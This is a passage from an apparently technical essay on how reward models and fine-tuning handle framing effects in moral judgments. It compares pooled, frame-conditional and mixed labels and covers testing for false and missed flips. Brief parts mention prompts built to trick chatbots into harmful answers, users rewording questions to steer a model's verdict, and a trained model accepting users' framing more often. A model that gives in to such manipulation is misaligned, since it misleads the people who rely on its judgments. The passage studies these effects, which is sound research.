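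They prove that reward models trained this way rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of winning against all the available replies, including itself, which counts as half a win. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the replies, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

With only two options, this adds little to the earlier result. If people compare the sure programme with the gamble, and both wordings are equally common, they choose the sure programme 47% of the time and the learned scores reproduce that share. Problems arise when there are more than two options, or when it matters how strongly people favour one.

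Suppose that raters would give two replies, A and B, the following scores for moral quality:

| | First frame (weight 0.6) | Second frame (weight 0.4) | Average score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Reply B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 40% |

Raters who read the first frame always pick A by a small margin, and those who read the second always pick B by a large one. A wins 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55, against 0.45 for B. The reward model therefore learns to score A higher, although B's average score is almost twice A's. If the builder had collected scores instead of comparisons and trained the model to predict them by least squares (which penalises the squared error), the model would have learned the averages and ranked B first.

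The comparisons can't show this difference. If B's score in the second frame were 0.01 instead of 1, every rater would make the same choices, but B's average would fall to 0.304, below A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that uses only comparisons, however many, can always recover the ranking by average score.

Adding a third reply can reverse the reward model's ranking of the first two, through the mix of frames alone. If reply C scores 0.1 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, A beats C only in the first frame and so wins 60% of those comparisons, while B always beats C. The Borda count of A is now (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57 and that of B is (0.5 + 0.4 + 1) / 3 = 0.63. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and 60% of raters still prefer A.

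Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent for each option and has the same spread for all of them. Framing effects like the one in the disease problem don't meet this condition, because the "saved" wording shifts choices toward one particular option.

Whether the Borda ranking is a problem depends on where the strong scores come from. In the table, B leads on average score because of a single extreme score in the less common frame. If that frame points out something that raters overlooked in the other, comparisons discard important information about how much it matters. If the frame only adds loaded language, comparisons limit how much that language can distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues see the same trade-off with groups of people, where giving weight to intense preferences can protect a needy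 minority or give extremists more influence.

#### A test with two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public set of comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained one model on each half and a third on both, without marking which instruction applied to each comparison. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, the model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined one 25.1%. The two groups of raters were answering different questions, and neither group was told to make the compromise that the combined model learned.

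They also trained models that give each reply a distribution of scores instead of one score. The spread of these distributions can reveal context that nobody recorded. In one version, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. A builder could use the same method to look for unlabelled frames in old comparison data, although a low percentage could also result from differences between raters or something else.

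A distribution of scores for each reply still leaves out which scores belong together. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, demonstrate this with two groups of people, and it applies equally to frames. Suppose that a model recommends two measures out of three, and that two equally common frames give them these scores:

| | First frame | Second frame |
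|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 1 | 0 |
| Measure B | 1 | 0 |
| Measure C | 0 | 1 |

Measures A, B and C all have the same distribution, half ones and half zeros. But A and B together score 2 in one frame and 0 in the other, while A and C together score 1 in both. The separate distributions can't show which pair's total depends on framing. According to Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, this limitation is harmless when a model gives a single reply but harmful when it makes a series of decisions. Their solution is to learn several complete sets of scores, each keeping one group's preferences together.

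### Experiments with visible context

Pitis and colleagues ran the experiment closest to frame-conditional training. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two replies depends on a stated context. In one example, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply discusses nutrition and history, the other economics, and the context specifies which the user cares about. Every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference, so a model that isn't given the context can do no better than chance.

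They then trained a reward model on about 34,000 comparisons, most of them from these data, and tested it on requests it hadn't seen. Its accuracy was:

| | Context absent | Context visible, before this training | Context visible, after this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context states a criterion | 51% | 87% | 98.5% |
| Context describes a situation | 51% | 75% | 96.2% |

The results fit the calculation. The two opposite preferences cancel out when the context is absent, but a model that sees the context can learn to reverse its answer almost perfectly. People who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with the labels 97% and 95% of the time, so the trained model was about as accurate as people on these rather easy examples.

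Including context in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate replies at random, which should reduce agreement with the original preferences to 50%. On one dataset, the untrained version of their reward model still gave ratings that matched those preferences 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the trained version. So a model may show no framing effect because it has learned that the frame is irrelevant, or because it hardly uses that part of the input.

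For moral verdicts, the main limitation is that the contexts in this experiment are good reasons to change the answer. Someone entering a business competition needs the economic essay. The experiment shows that a model can learn to change its answer with the context, as training on frame-conditional labels requires, but not whether it should do so when the only change is from "saved" to "die".

### Predicting individuals and predicting the average

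For comparison, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on disagreement among annotators, the people who label data. Systems predict the distribution of labels on each text in one task and each annotator's label in the other, using the same data. The four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another.

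The three best systems overall on the first task all predicted each annotator's label and then combined the predictions into a soft label, a distribution over the possible labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system. For each annotator, the researchers showed language models ten texts with that person's labels and asked how the same person would label a new text. The models learned some personal habits, such as one annotator's preference for the middle of the scale, but they often predicted full agreement on texts that looked simple yet divided annotators.

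The evidence is mixed on whether a builder should always train on the more detailed labels and average afterwards. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, a system that used no information about individual annotators tied for first place in predicting distributions. Both it and the overall winner were off by about 21 percentage points per text, compared with 26 for a baseline that always gave the most frequent distribution. The system that placed third overall was off by 22 points, even though it predicted individuals slightly less well than always guessing the most frequent label (31.9% errors against 31.6%). A system can evidently predict averages well without predicting individuals well. The systems also differed in size, training data and many other ways, so the ranking is not a controlled test of the two kinds of label.

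Frames also differ considerably from annotators. Annotators are people whose views may deserve a hearing, and giving each an equal share of the soft label is a natural way to respect that. This reason doesn't apply to "saved" and "die", which are wordings. The same person could have read either, and might regard one of the two resulting verdicts as a mistake.

A user who asks for moral advice is usually not one of the annotators, so some kind of average over them is hard to avoid. But the user's question always has a particular framing, which a model trained on frame-conditional labels can respond to. Every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in training, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, but users constantly word questions in ways that no builder has labelled.

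### Whether invariance spreads to other kinds of framing

A pooled label that gives two wordings the same target teaches a model to treat those two alike, but we can't tell from the calculation how the model will treat a third wording, let alone a change in order or point of view.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*. They tested reward models on 28 changes that should not affect which of two replies is better, including typos, extra quotation marks, translation into Spanish and back, and renamed variables in computer code. They then trained three versions of a reward model. The standard version learned from replies with human scores. Another also learned from paraphrases of the replies, each with the same score as the original, which is the counterpart of a pooled label on visible frames. The last version used the paraphrases in a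 penalty. For a reply y with score s and paraphrase y′, the quantity to minimise was

(R(y) − s)² + α · (R(y) − R(y′))²

where R is the model's score and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards giving both wordings the same score.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost under changes *other* than paraphrase, none of which it had met in training:

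| Test data | Standard | Same score for paraphrases | Penalty for different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

Invariance to paraphrase did generalise, and the penalty worked better than shared scores alone. However, the penalty lowered accuracy on the original replies in all four sets, by between 1.7 points on reasoning and 5.7 on safety. On the changed replies, the penalised model was three to four points more accurate than the standard one in three sets, but less accurate on safety (73.1% against 75.3%). Its smaller drop in accuracy on safety when replies were changed therefore mainly reflects a lower starting point.

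Typos and quotation marks are a long way from moral framing. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, compared plain paraphrase with three kinds of framing on moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Each kind of framing aimed to favour the option that the model had rejected at first. The ranges below are for three models with seven to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model):

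| Kind of framing | Decisions reversed by framing | Decisions reversed by paraphrase of the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Retelling that highlights certain values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Stressing short-term or long-term consequences | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid description | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid description had no more effect than paraphrase, while value-laden retelling had about twice as much. Paraphrase affected Llama-3.1-8B the least of the three models, but value-laden retelling affected a different model the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a builder can't assume that a model that is stable under paraphrase will also be stable under value-laden retelling. Some retellings may also change the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the ideology is harmful. Some of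 the reversals may therefore be reasonable responses to different information.

A study of robots suggests that a model can become more stable without any training on paraphrases. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models a robot's actions and asked how far it had achieved a goal, which they worded in several equivalent ways. When the wordings differed by synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave the same actions both a failing and a passing score in 15% of cases. When they switched between describing an action and describing its result, it did so in 30%. A much smaller model, trained specifically on scored robot actions, contradicted itself in 3% and 9% of cases, respectively. Neither larger size nor explicit reasoning reliably helped the general-purpose models. The small model had an advantage because the benchmark draws on data from the same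 project that produced the model. Still, learning what makes an action successful may make a model's scores depend less on wording, though moral verdicts offer no equally clear measure of success to train on.

#### More stable under reordering, more accepting of the user's framing

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, provides the clearest warning for moral judgment. A small Gemma-4 model argued about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each from the standpoint of five ethical theories. The model compared its arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged better. It judged every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if its preference changed with the order.

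The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from other sources:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Siding with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct choice of a fable's moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

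Sensitivity to the order of the options fell by more than half, but acceptance of the user's framing rose. The trained model itself classified which replies accepted the framing, which would be weak evidence for the rise on its own. Classifications by a larger model not used in the training also showed a rise, of 4.3 points, though the two models often disagreed about individual replies.

Giving the original model four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, produced an even sharper contrast. Only 2.1% of its verdicts then changed with the order of the options, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. The examples did reduce how often it sided with the narrator, to 26.8%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to give a firm verdict starts from whatever the user has said because that is easiest.

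The trained model's stability on one task didn't carry over to another. When it judged which of two human-written arguments was better, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

These results don't show that pooled labels would have the same side effect. The researchers rewarded good arguments rather than matching a distribution of human verdicts, and they trained only one model size, with one run per configuration. "Order" here also means the order of two options within a question, whereas Troop and Lagnado varied the order of whole cases. But a builder who trains a model to ignore one kind of framing, and then measures only that kind, could easily miss growing sensitivity to another.

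### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare training a model on a separate label for each framing with training the same model on pooled labels for the same moral cases. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that models' moral positions depend heavily on whether a question contains a negation. The paper lists combining answers across several framings and training on negated questions among the remedies that researchers still have to develop and evaluate.

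The closest attempt to train a model to respond differently to one framing deals with factual claims. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) rewrote more than 190,000 true and false statements in five styles, for example by adding that something "is widely acknowledged". They wanted models to accept more false claims in one style and otherwise behave normally. When they relabelled the false claims in that style as true, the model called far too many claims true and its overall performance dropped sharply. Keeping the correct labels and reducing the penalty for errors on false claims in that style worked better. With suitable settings, this changed which false claims the model accepted while overall accuracy held steady.

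In the calculation for visible frames, each frame's label affects only that frame's output, but the failed relabelling shows that a real model may apply what it learned from one frame much more widely. Moral labels might cause less trouble, because 0.72 and 0.22 are less contradictory than "true" and "false" for the same claim, but nobody seems to have checked. A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same cases, wordings and judges, and vary only the labels. The test set would need both new cases in familiar frames and kinds of framing that neither copy had seen in training.

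## Pooling over some framings and keeping others apart

A builder can decide separately whether each difference in framing matters to the verdict, so the whole dataset doesn't need the same kind of label. The training target can average verdicts across differences that should not matter and keep them separate across differences that may.

To build this mixed target, the builder first stores every verdict under its full frame, then splits each frame f into two parts. Let r stand for the features that may change the verdict, according to the relevance decisions, and s for the features that may not. The target for case x is

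t(v | x, r) = Σ_s w_s · p(v | x, r, s)

Every version of the case with the same r gets the same target, whatever its s. The model still receives the whole text, but it learns in training that s does not affect the target. The formula gives the pooled label if no feature may count and the frame-conditional labels if every feature may.

### A worked case

In an invented case, someone can steer a runaway motorboat away from a group of swimmers and towards a single one. Some versions describe the outcomes as lives saved and others as deaths, and either "you" or a third person is at the wheel. The builder has decided that wording is irrelevant but that point of view may count, because readers know more about their own abilities than a short text can convey about a stranger. The shares who judge the act permissible are:

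| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Average over wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Third person | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The mixed target is 0.40 for both "you" texts and 0.60 for both third-person texts. Averaging all four shares gives 0.50 and removes the difference between the points of view. Knowing the full frame would reduce uncertainty about a verdict by 0.059 bits. The mixed target keeps the 0.029 bits that come from point of view and drops the 0.030 that come from wording.

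If 75% of the judges in the "you" versions had read "saved", counting their votes together would give 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.45 instead of 0.40.

Survey researchers face the same issue in conjoint analysis, where people evaluate profiles, such as those of political candidates, that vary in several attributes. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) point out that the average effect of one attribute depends on how the researcher weights the others, and that most experiments weight every profile equally.

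Whatever the weights are, they should be the same for both points of view. Suppose that 75% of the "you" judges read "saved" and 75% of the third-person judges read "die". Counting votes would then give 0.45 and 0.55, which halves the gap between the points of view. With the proportions reversed, the figures would be 0.35 and 0.65. In both cases, the gap would partly reflect the effect of wording, which the builder meant to remove.

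### When wording matters for only one point of view

Now change the third-person figures so that wording affects only the verdicts about "you":

| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Average over wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Third person | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The targets are again 0.40 and 0.60, so the targets alone don't distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the points of view differ by 20 points under either wording, so the gap stays at 20 points whenever both use the same weights. Here they differ by 10 points under "saved" and 30 under "die", so the gap depends on the weights. With 75% of the weight on "saved", the targets would be 0.45 and 0.60, only 15 points apart.

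Having decided that wording is irrelevant, the builder is still justified in averaging over it, but should find out why "die" affects only readers who imagine themselves at the wheel. Perhaps they expect to feel guilty. If that expectation distorts their verdicts and the "saved" figures are sound, the true difference between the points of view is 10 points. Averaging would then have added 10 points from wording, producing the 20-point gap in the targets and making part of an irrelevant effect look like a relevant difference between points of view.

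Opposite effects can also cancel out. If "die" lowered approval from 0.50 to 0.30 for "you" and raised it from 0.50 to 0.70 for the third person, overall approval would be 0.50 under both wordings, and the average effect would be zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that average effects can mask such interactions. A builder should therefore compare the separate shares before pooling them.

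### Too few verdicts per frame

Keeping frames apart quickly increases the number of verdicts needed. Three wordings, two orders and two points of view make 12 combinations for each case. With 20 judges per combination, a case needs 240 verdicts, and a share near one half still has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the builder decides that wording and order are both irrelevant, pooling the same 240 verdicts gives one label for each point of view, with 120 judges per label, and lowers the standard error to below five points.

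Most datasets have far fewer labels per item than this. *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning* (Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan, 2020) notes that an item often has as few as five labels, too few to represent the views of the people who might have judged it. If 60 verdicts on a case were divided evenly among 12 cells, each cell would also have five.

How many verdicts are enough depends on their purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 people's answers on whether one sentence follows from the other. Kohli trained models on labels from random subsets of these answers. The table gives the share of the total improvement, from majority-vote labels to labels from all 100 answers, that each subset achieved:

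| Answers per item | Matching the human distribution | Recognising which items people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten answers per item were nearly enough to match the human shares, but recognising disputed items took 20 to 50. Kohli did not test whether models learn the difference between two versions of an item, which they would need to learn from frame-conditional labels. Learning this difference probably takes more data, because the difference between two independent shares has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either share.

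Kohli also improved results for small samples by adding a third of an imaginary vote to each of the three possible answers. This raised the 91% at ten answers per item to 99%, but did not clearly help models to recognise disputed items.

#### Partial pooling

Partial pooling also adds imaginary votes, but it takes them from the other frames of the case instead of assuming an even split. Suppose that 14 of 20 judges approve of an act in one frame and 8 of 20 in another. The shares are 0.70 and 0.40, with an average of 0.55. The builder treats this average as a prior, an estimate for each frame before seeing that frame's own verdicts, and decides that the prior is worth 20 verdicts. With k approvals among n judges, a prior share c and a prior worth m verdicts, the new estimate is

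(k + m · c) / (n + m)

The estimate is (14 + 11) / 40 = 0.625 for the first frame and (8 + 11) / 40 = 0.475 for the second, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. With ten times as many judges and the same shares, the estimates would be 0.69 and 0.41, because the 20 imaginary verdicts would be a small part of the total.

A tutorial for Stan, a program for statistical modelling, demonstrates partial pooling on 18 baseball players. It estimates each player's batting average from his first 45 attempts and also gives his results for the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in his first 45 attempts, a rate of 0.40. Partial pooling lowered the estimate to 0.32, and he hit 0.35 for the rest of the season. Across all 18 players, the tutorial's figures imply that the early rates were wrong by about 5.9 percentage points on average and the partially pooled estimates by about 3.4. Using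 the overall average for everyone reduced the error to about 3.1, so with small samples, separate estimates can be less accurate than a single pooled one.

Choosing the value of m is harder. Even with 18 players, the tutorial's 80% interval for the prior's weight ran from about 25 to 225 attempts. Two frames of one case give almost no information about m, so a builder has to estimate it from many cases by measuring how much verdicts usually vary between frames beyond chance. The form of the model also affects the results. A second version of the baseball analysis, which works with log odds instead of probabilities, gave the players a narrower range of estimates, 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.22 to 0.32 in the first.

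Another way to reduce the data needed is to assume that the effects of framing add together. Twelve cells then need only five figures: a baseline, two for the wordings, one for order and one for point of view. This assumption fails when wording matters only in the "you" point of view.

Partial pooling can't replace deciding which differences are relevant, because it responds to the amount of data and not to the reasons for a difference. With the 1981 group sizes and a prior worth 20 verdicts, the disease problem's shares would move only from 0.72 and 0.22 to 0.69 and 0.25. If wording is irrelevant, the builder should average over it completely. Partial pooling is for differences that the builder wants to keep but has too few verdicts to measure well.

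#### Letting the verdicts decide what to pool

Some methods group cases by how similar their verdicts are. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan enlarge each item's small sample of labels by adding the labels of all other items with similar label distributions. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, use a related idea to learn when context matters morally. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about acts in 300 scenarios, such as a farmer shooting a stranger who approaches his barn at night. Their system, COMETH, puts scenarios with the same kind of act into one moral context if their verdicts are similar, and starts a new context if they differ by more than a threshold. A second component looks for features that the scenarios in a context share and uses them to place new scenarios. COMETH predicted the majority verdict in about 60% of scenarios on average,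 compared with about 30% for language models that received the scenarios directly.

This is a reasonable way to learn from differences in the *facts* of a case, but applied to framing, it would do the opposite of what a builder wants. COMETH's threshold is 0.12 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, and the two wordings of the disease problem are more than 0.5 apart, so the system would probably assign them to separate contexts even though the builder has marked the wording as irrelevant. It would also merge two frames with similar verdicts even if the difference between them was a good reason to judge differently.

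### Frames that the model can't see in use

A builder may know the order in which judges read the cases, but a user who asks about one case usually provides no earlier one. Machine-learning researchers use the term privileged information for anything that is available during training but not in use. (In a long conversation the user may have asked about another case first, and order is then part of the model's input.)

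Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, introduced a method called TRAM for training with such information. The network has a shared part that processes the ordinary input, followed by two output branches, or heads. For the court applications, it would work like this:

1. The shared part reads the text of the multiple sclerosis application and turns it into a set of features.
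2. The first head receives these features and the order, and learns to predict the verdict from both.
3. The second head receives only the features and learns to predict the same verdict without the order.
4. Errors by the first head adjust the shared part. Errors by the second head adjust only that head.
5. After training, the builder discards the first head and uses the second.

TRAM aims to keep the shared features free of label noise. Collier and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels at random. A network that is told who gave each label can attribute the random labels to that person, so it doesn't have to distort the features it learns from the input to fit them. In their tests on images with unreliable labels, TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1% on one dataset and from 71.7% to 72.5% on another.

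The second head still has no access to the order, so its best prediction is the average over both orders, 0.50, the same as for a model trained without the order. Collier and colleagues designed the second head to approximate this kind of average.

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, doubt that the extra information helps at all. They repeated one of the original simulations, in which 30% of labels are random and the rest follow a known curve. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but after enough training both reached the same average of good and random labels instead of the true curve. Replacing the privileged information with zeros did not change TRAM's performance, so Provodin and colleagues attribute its advantage to the network's design. TRAM brought no improvement on four real datasets, covering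 online purchases, heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking. On the smoking and drinking dataset, it was less accurate than the ordinary network, at 66.5% against 69.1%.

The privileged information in those four datasets did not describe annotators, so the results don't rule out a benefit where some annotators are unreliable. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues found that TRAM raised accuracy from 55.0% to 64.9% on pictures with mostly wrong labels and detailed information about each annotation. It brought no gain on two datasets with only coarse information. When the researchers used the label itself as the privileged information, accuracy on the first dataset fell to 38.3%, because the network could copy the label and learned little from the pictures.

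"When Does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?" concludes that privileged information helps most when it lets a network separate wrong labels from correct ones and memorise the wrong ones without using the image. Reading order would do this only if judges who read a case second were mistaken, and the relevance decision for the court applications doesn't settle whether they were. A builder who believed they were mistaken could simply leave their verdicts out.

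*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much better a model could predict if it always had the extra information from how much of that advantage remains once the information is gone. This debate often mixes up the two. For the multiple sclerosis application, knowing the order reduces uncertainty about a verdict by about 0.04 bits. A network can't use that relationship when the order is missing, however well it has learned it.

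TRAM may therefore help a model learn from limited data, but the builder still has to decide whether to aim for 0.62 (the share who granted the application when it came first), 0.39 (the share when it came second) or the average.

### When people disagree about relevance

Two people who review the motorboat case may agree about whether to pool over wording but disagree about whether to pool over point of view. One wants targets of 0.40 and 0.60, and the other wants 0.50 for both. Averaging their targets gives 0.45 and 0.55, which neither of them believes is right.

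It is better to keep both sets of targets and record the decision behind each. The builder can train one model on each set, or a single model whose input includes the decision that applies. Comparing the outputs shows how many cases the dispute affects. If the two sets lead to the same advice in nearly all cases, the disagreement can be resolved later.

Alternatively, the builder can train the model to report the disagreement. Whichever version the user writes, the model should answer that 40% of judges allow the act when "you" are at the wheel and 60% allow it when someone else is. The answer then stays the same across framings while still showing that people's verdicts change. This requires verdicts for every framing the answer mentions, and it doesn't help when a system has to act rather than describe what people think.

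### How each scheme fails

Frame-conditional labels let users choose their verdict. Suppose that someone wants to hear that steering the boat towards the single swimmer is permissible. The table shows the approval that a perfectly trained model would report for each way of asking:

| How the user asks | Frame-conditional | Mixed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" am at the wheel, lives saved | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
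| "I" am at the wheel, deaths | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "My friend" is at the wheel, lives saved | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "My friend" is at the wheel, deaths | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With frame-conditional labels, a user can raise approval from 0.30 to 0.70 by changing the wording but not the outcomes. The mixed target prevents this, but a user can still raise approval from 0.40 to 0.60 by attributing the act to a friend. Users can exploit any difference that the builder treats as relevant, particularly if it is as easy to misreport as who is acting. Only the pooled label prevents both kinds of manipulation, but it ignores a difference that the builder considered relevant.

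People may misread a pooled label. If 95% of judges approve under one wording and 5% under the other, the label is 0.50, although the judges nearly agree under each wording. Singh and colleagues found that models trained on soft labels tend to reproduce such splits, so a user could take the output to mean that the moral question is finely balanced. A system that passes uncertain cases to a human reviewer would also pass on this one, but the reviewer would see only one wording and might find nothing difficult about it. Mixed targets carry the same risk within each group of pooled frames. The builder can reduce the risk by storing the gap between the frames with the average and training the model to report both.

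No scheme has a label for a frame that nobody tested. A model with frame-conditional training will answer a new frame according to the familiar frames it resembles, and that answer may not match how people would respond. A pooled label can be applied to the new frame, but its value depends on which frames the builder included. If a third wording produced 10% approval for "you" in the motorboat case, the equal-weight average would fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

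Partial pooling can give a rough forecast of the approval rate under a new frame. With an average of 0.55 and a prior worth 20 verdicts, that rate would probably lie between about one third and three quarters. This wide range applies only if the new frame is of the same kind as the old ones. For example, verdicts under several wordings can suggest how another wording might affect people, but not how a different order might.

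## Testing whether a model responds to the right framings

A trained model can make two kinds of mistake about framing. It makes a **false flip** when its verdict changes between two versions of a case that differ only in ways that should not matter. For example, it might recommend a different programme when the outcome for 600 people is described as "400 will die" instead of "200 will be saved". It makes a **missed flip** when its verdict stays the same although the difference between the versions should have changed it, as when it gives the same verdict on a lie that protects a friend and a lie that robs him.

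Researchers often summarise a model's sensitivity to framing as a consistency score, the share of pairs on which its verdict stays the same. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues distinguish this from validity, which includes whether a judgment withstands the user's premises. A consistency score can't detect missed flips, and it can rank models in the wrong order. Here are two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
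|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant pairs on which the verdict flips | 3% | 20% |
| Relevant pairs on which the verdict changes as it should | 40% | 85% |
| Consistency score on irrelevant pairs | 97% | 80% |
| Average of the two error rates | 31.5% | 17.5% |

Model A scores much higher on consistency, but its verdict stays the same for 60% of the differences that should change it. A program that answered "permissible" to every question would score even higher on consistency, at 100%.

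Which model is better depends on how many of the differences that come up in use are relevant. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad and a share π of the differences are relevant. Model A's error rate is then 0.03(1 − π) + 0.60π and Model B's is 0.20(1 − π) + 0.15π, so Model A makes fewer mistakes when π is below about 0.27. A builder rarely knows π, so they should report the error rates for relevant and irrelevant differences separately.

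### Building the test

Pairs whose difference was marked "no" for relevance go into the irrelevant set. A relevant difference can still be too small to change the verdict, so the relevant set should include only pairs whose difference is large enough to do so. Pairs whose difference is undecided belong in neither set, but the builder can report them separately.

The relevant and irrelevant edits should also change similar amounts of text. If the irrelevant edits were typos and the relevant ones whole paragraphs, a model that reacted to the amount of new text would appear to tell them apart by relevance. An item in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how small a relevant edit can be. In it, a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". Replacing "shame" with "shave" changes the act from an assault to ordinary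 grooming. A matching irrelevant edit would replace "shame" with "humiliate".

A different group of people then judges each version. This gives the builder a distribution of human verdicts for every framing and confirms that the relevant edits change people's verdicts. The model answers each version many times, in a new session each time and under the same instructions. It also answers the original version again, which shows how much its verdicts vary without any edit (the noise floor).

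#### Subtracting the noise

Let n be the share of cases on which two answers to the identical text differ, and o the observed flip rate between two versions. Simply calculating o − n is slightly too low, because noise sometimes hides a real flip. If f is the true flip rate, verdicts are yes or no, and noise is the same in every case, then

o = f(1 − n) + (1 − f)n, so f = (o − n) / (1 − 2n)

If Model B has a noise floor of 8%, correcting for noise lowers its rate on irrelevant pairs from 20% to about 14% and raises its rate on relevant pairs from 85% to about 92%, so the uncorrected rates made it look worse on both kinds of pair.

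In practice noise is concentrated in the cases that a model finds difficult, so it's better to compare proportions within each case. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) do this for five paraphrases of a scenario. They measure the variance between paraphrases in the model's rate of choosing an action, then subtract the variance that chance alone would produce, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average rate and n is now the number of answers per paraphrase. With 100 answers and an average of 0.5, chance produces a standard deviation of five percentage points. Rates of 45% and 55% could easily come from the same underlying tendency, but rates of 20% and 80% could not.

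#### What each kind of label predicts

In the motorboat case, people's verdicts differed by 20 points between the wordings and by 20 between the points of view, and the builder had ruled out only the wording. A model that learned its labels perfectly would give these results, in percentage points:

| Training labels | Gap between wordings | Gap between points of view | Average distance from the human shares |
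|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-conditional | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Pooled | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Judged by the builder's own decisions, only the mixed labels avoid both errors. But in the last column the frame-conditional model ranks first and the other two tie, so that column is a poor overall score for a model that is supposed to resist some of people's framing effects. The gaps are more useful, and they also show shifts too small to reverse a majority.

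The human figures still help to explain a false flip. A 20-point gap between wordings suggests the model has learned the human framing effect. A 40-point gap would mean it had exaggerated the effect, which none of the three kinds of label predicts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder as evidence that models amplify human biases in moral decisions.

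All three schemes predict that a model will respond properly when the facts change, because a case with different facts has its own labels. But a model trained on pooled or mixed labels sees many rewordings that share a target, so it might overgeneralize and treat "shave" as a rewording of "shame". The relevant set should therefore include changes of fact as well as changes of framing.

### Evidence on false flips

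The largest set of measurements comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva published in March 2026. Another model edited their 2,939 forum dilemmas, and four models judged the originals and the edited versions. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. In a smaller experiment, the researchers left the dilemmas alone and changed the protocol, meaning the way they asked for the verdict. They either required an explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions into the system message, a separate text that tells a model how to behave. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped:

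| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Three runs on the original not unanimous |
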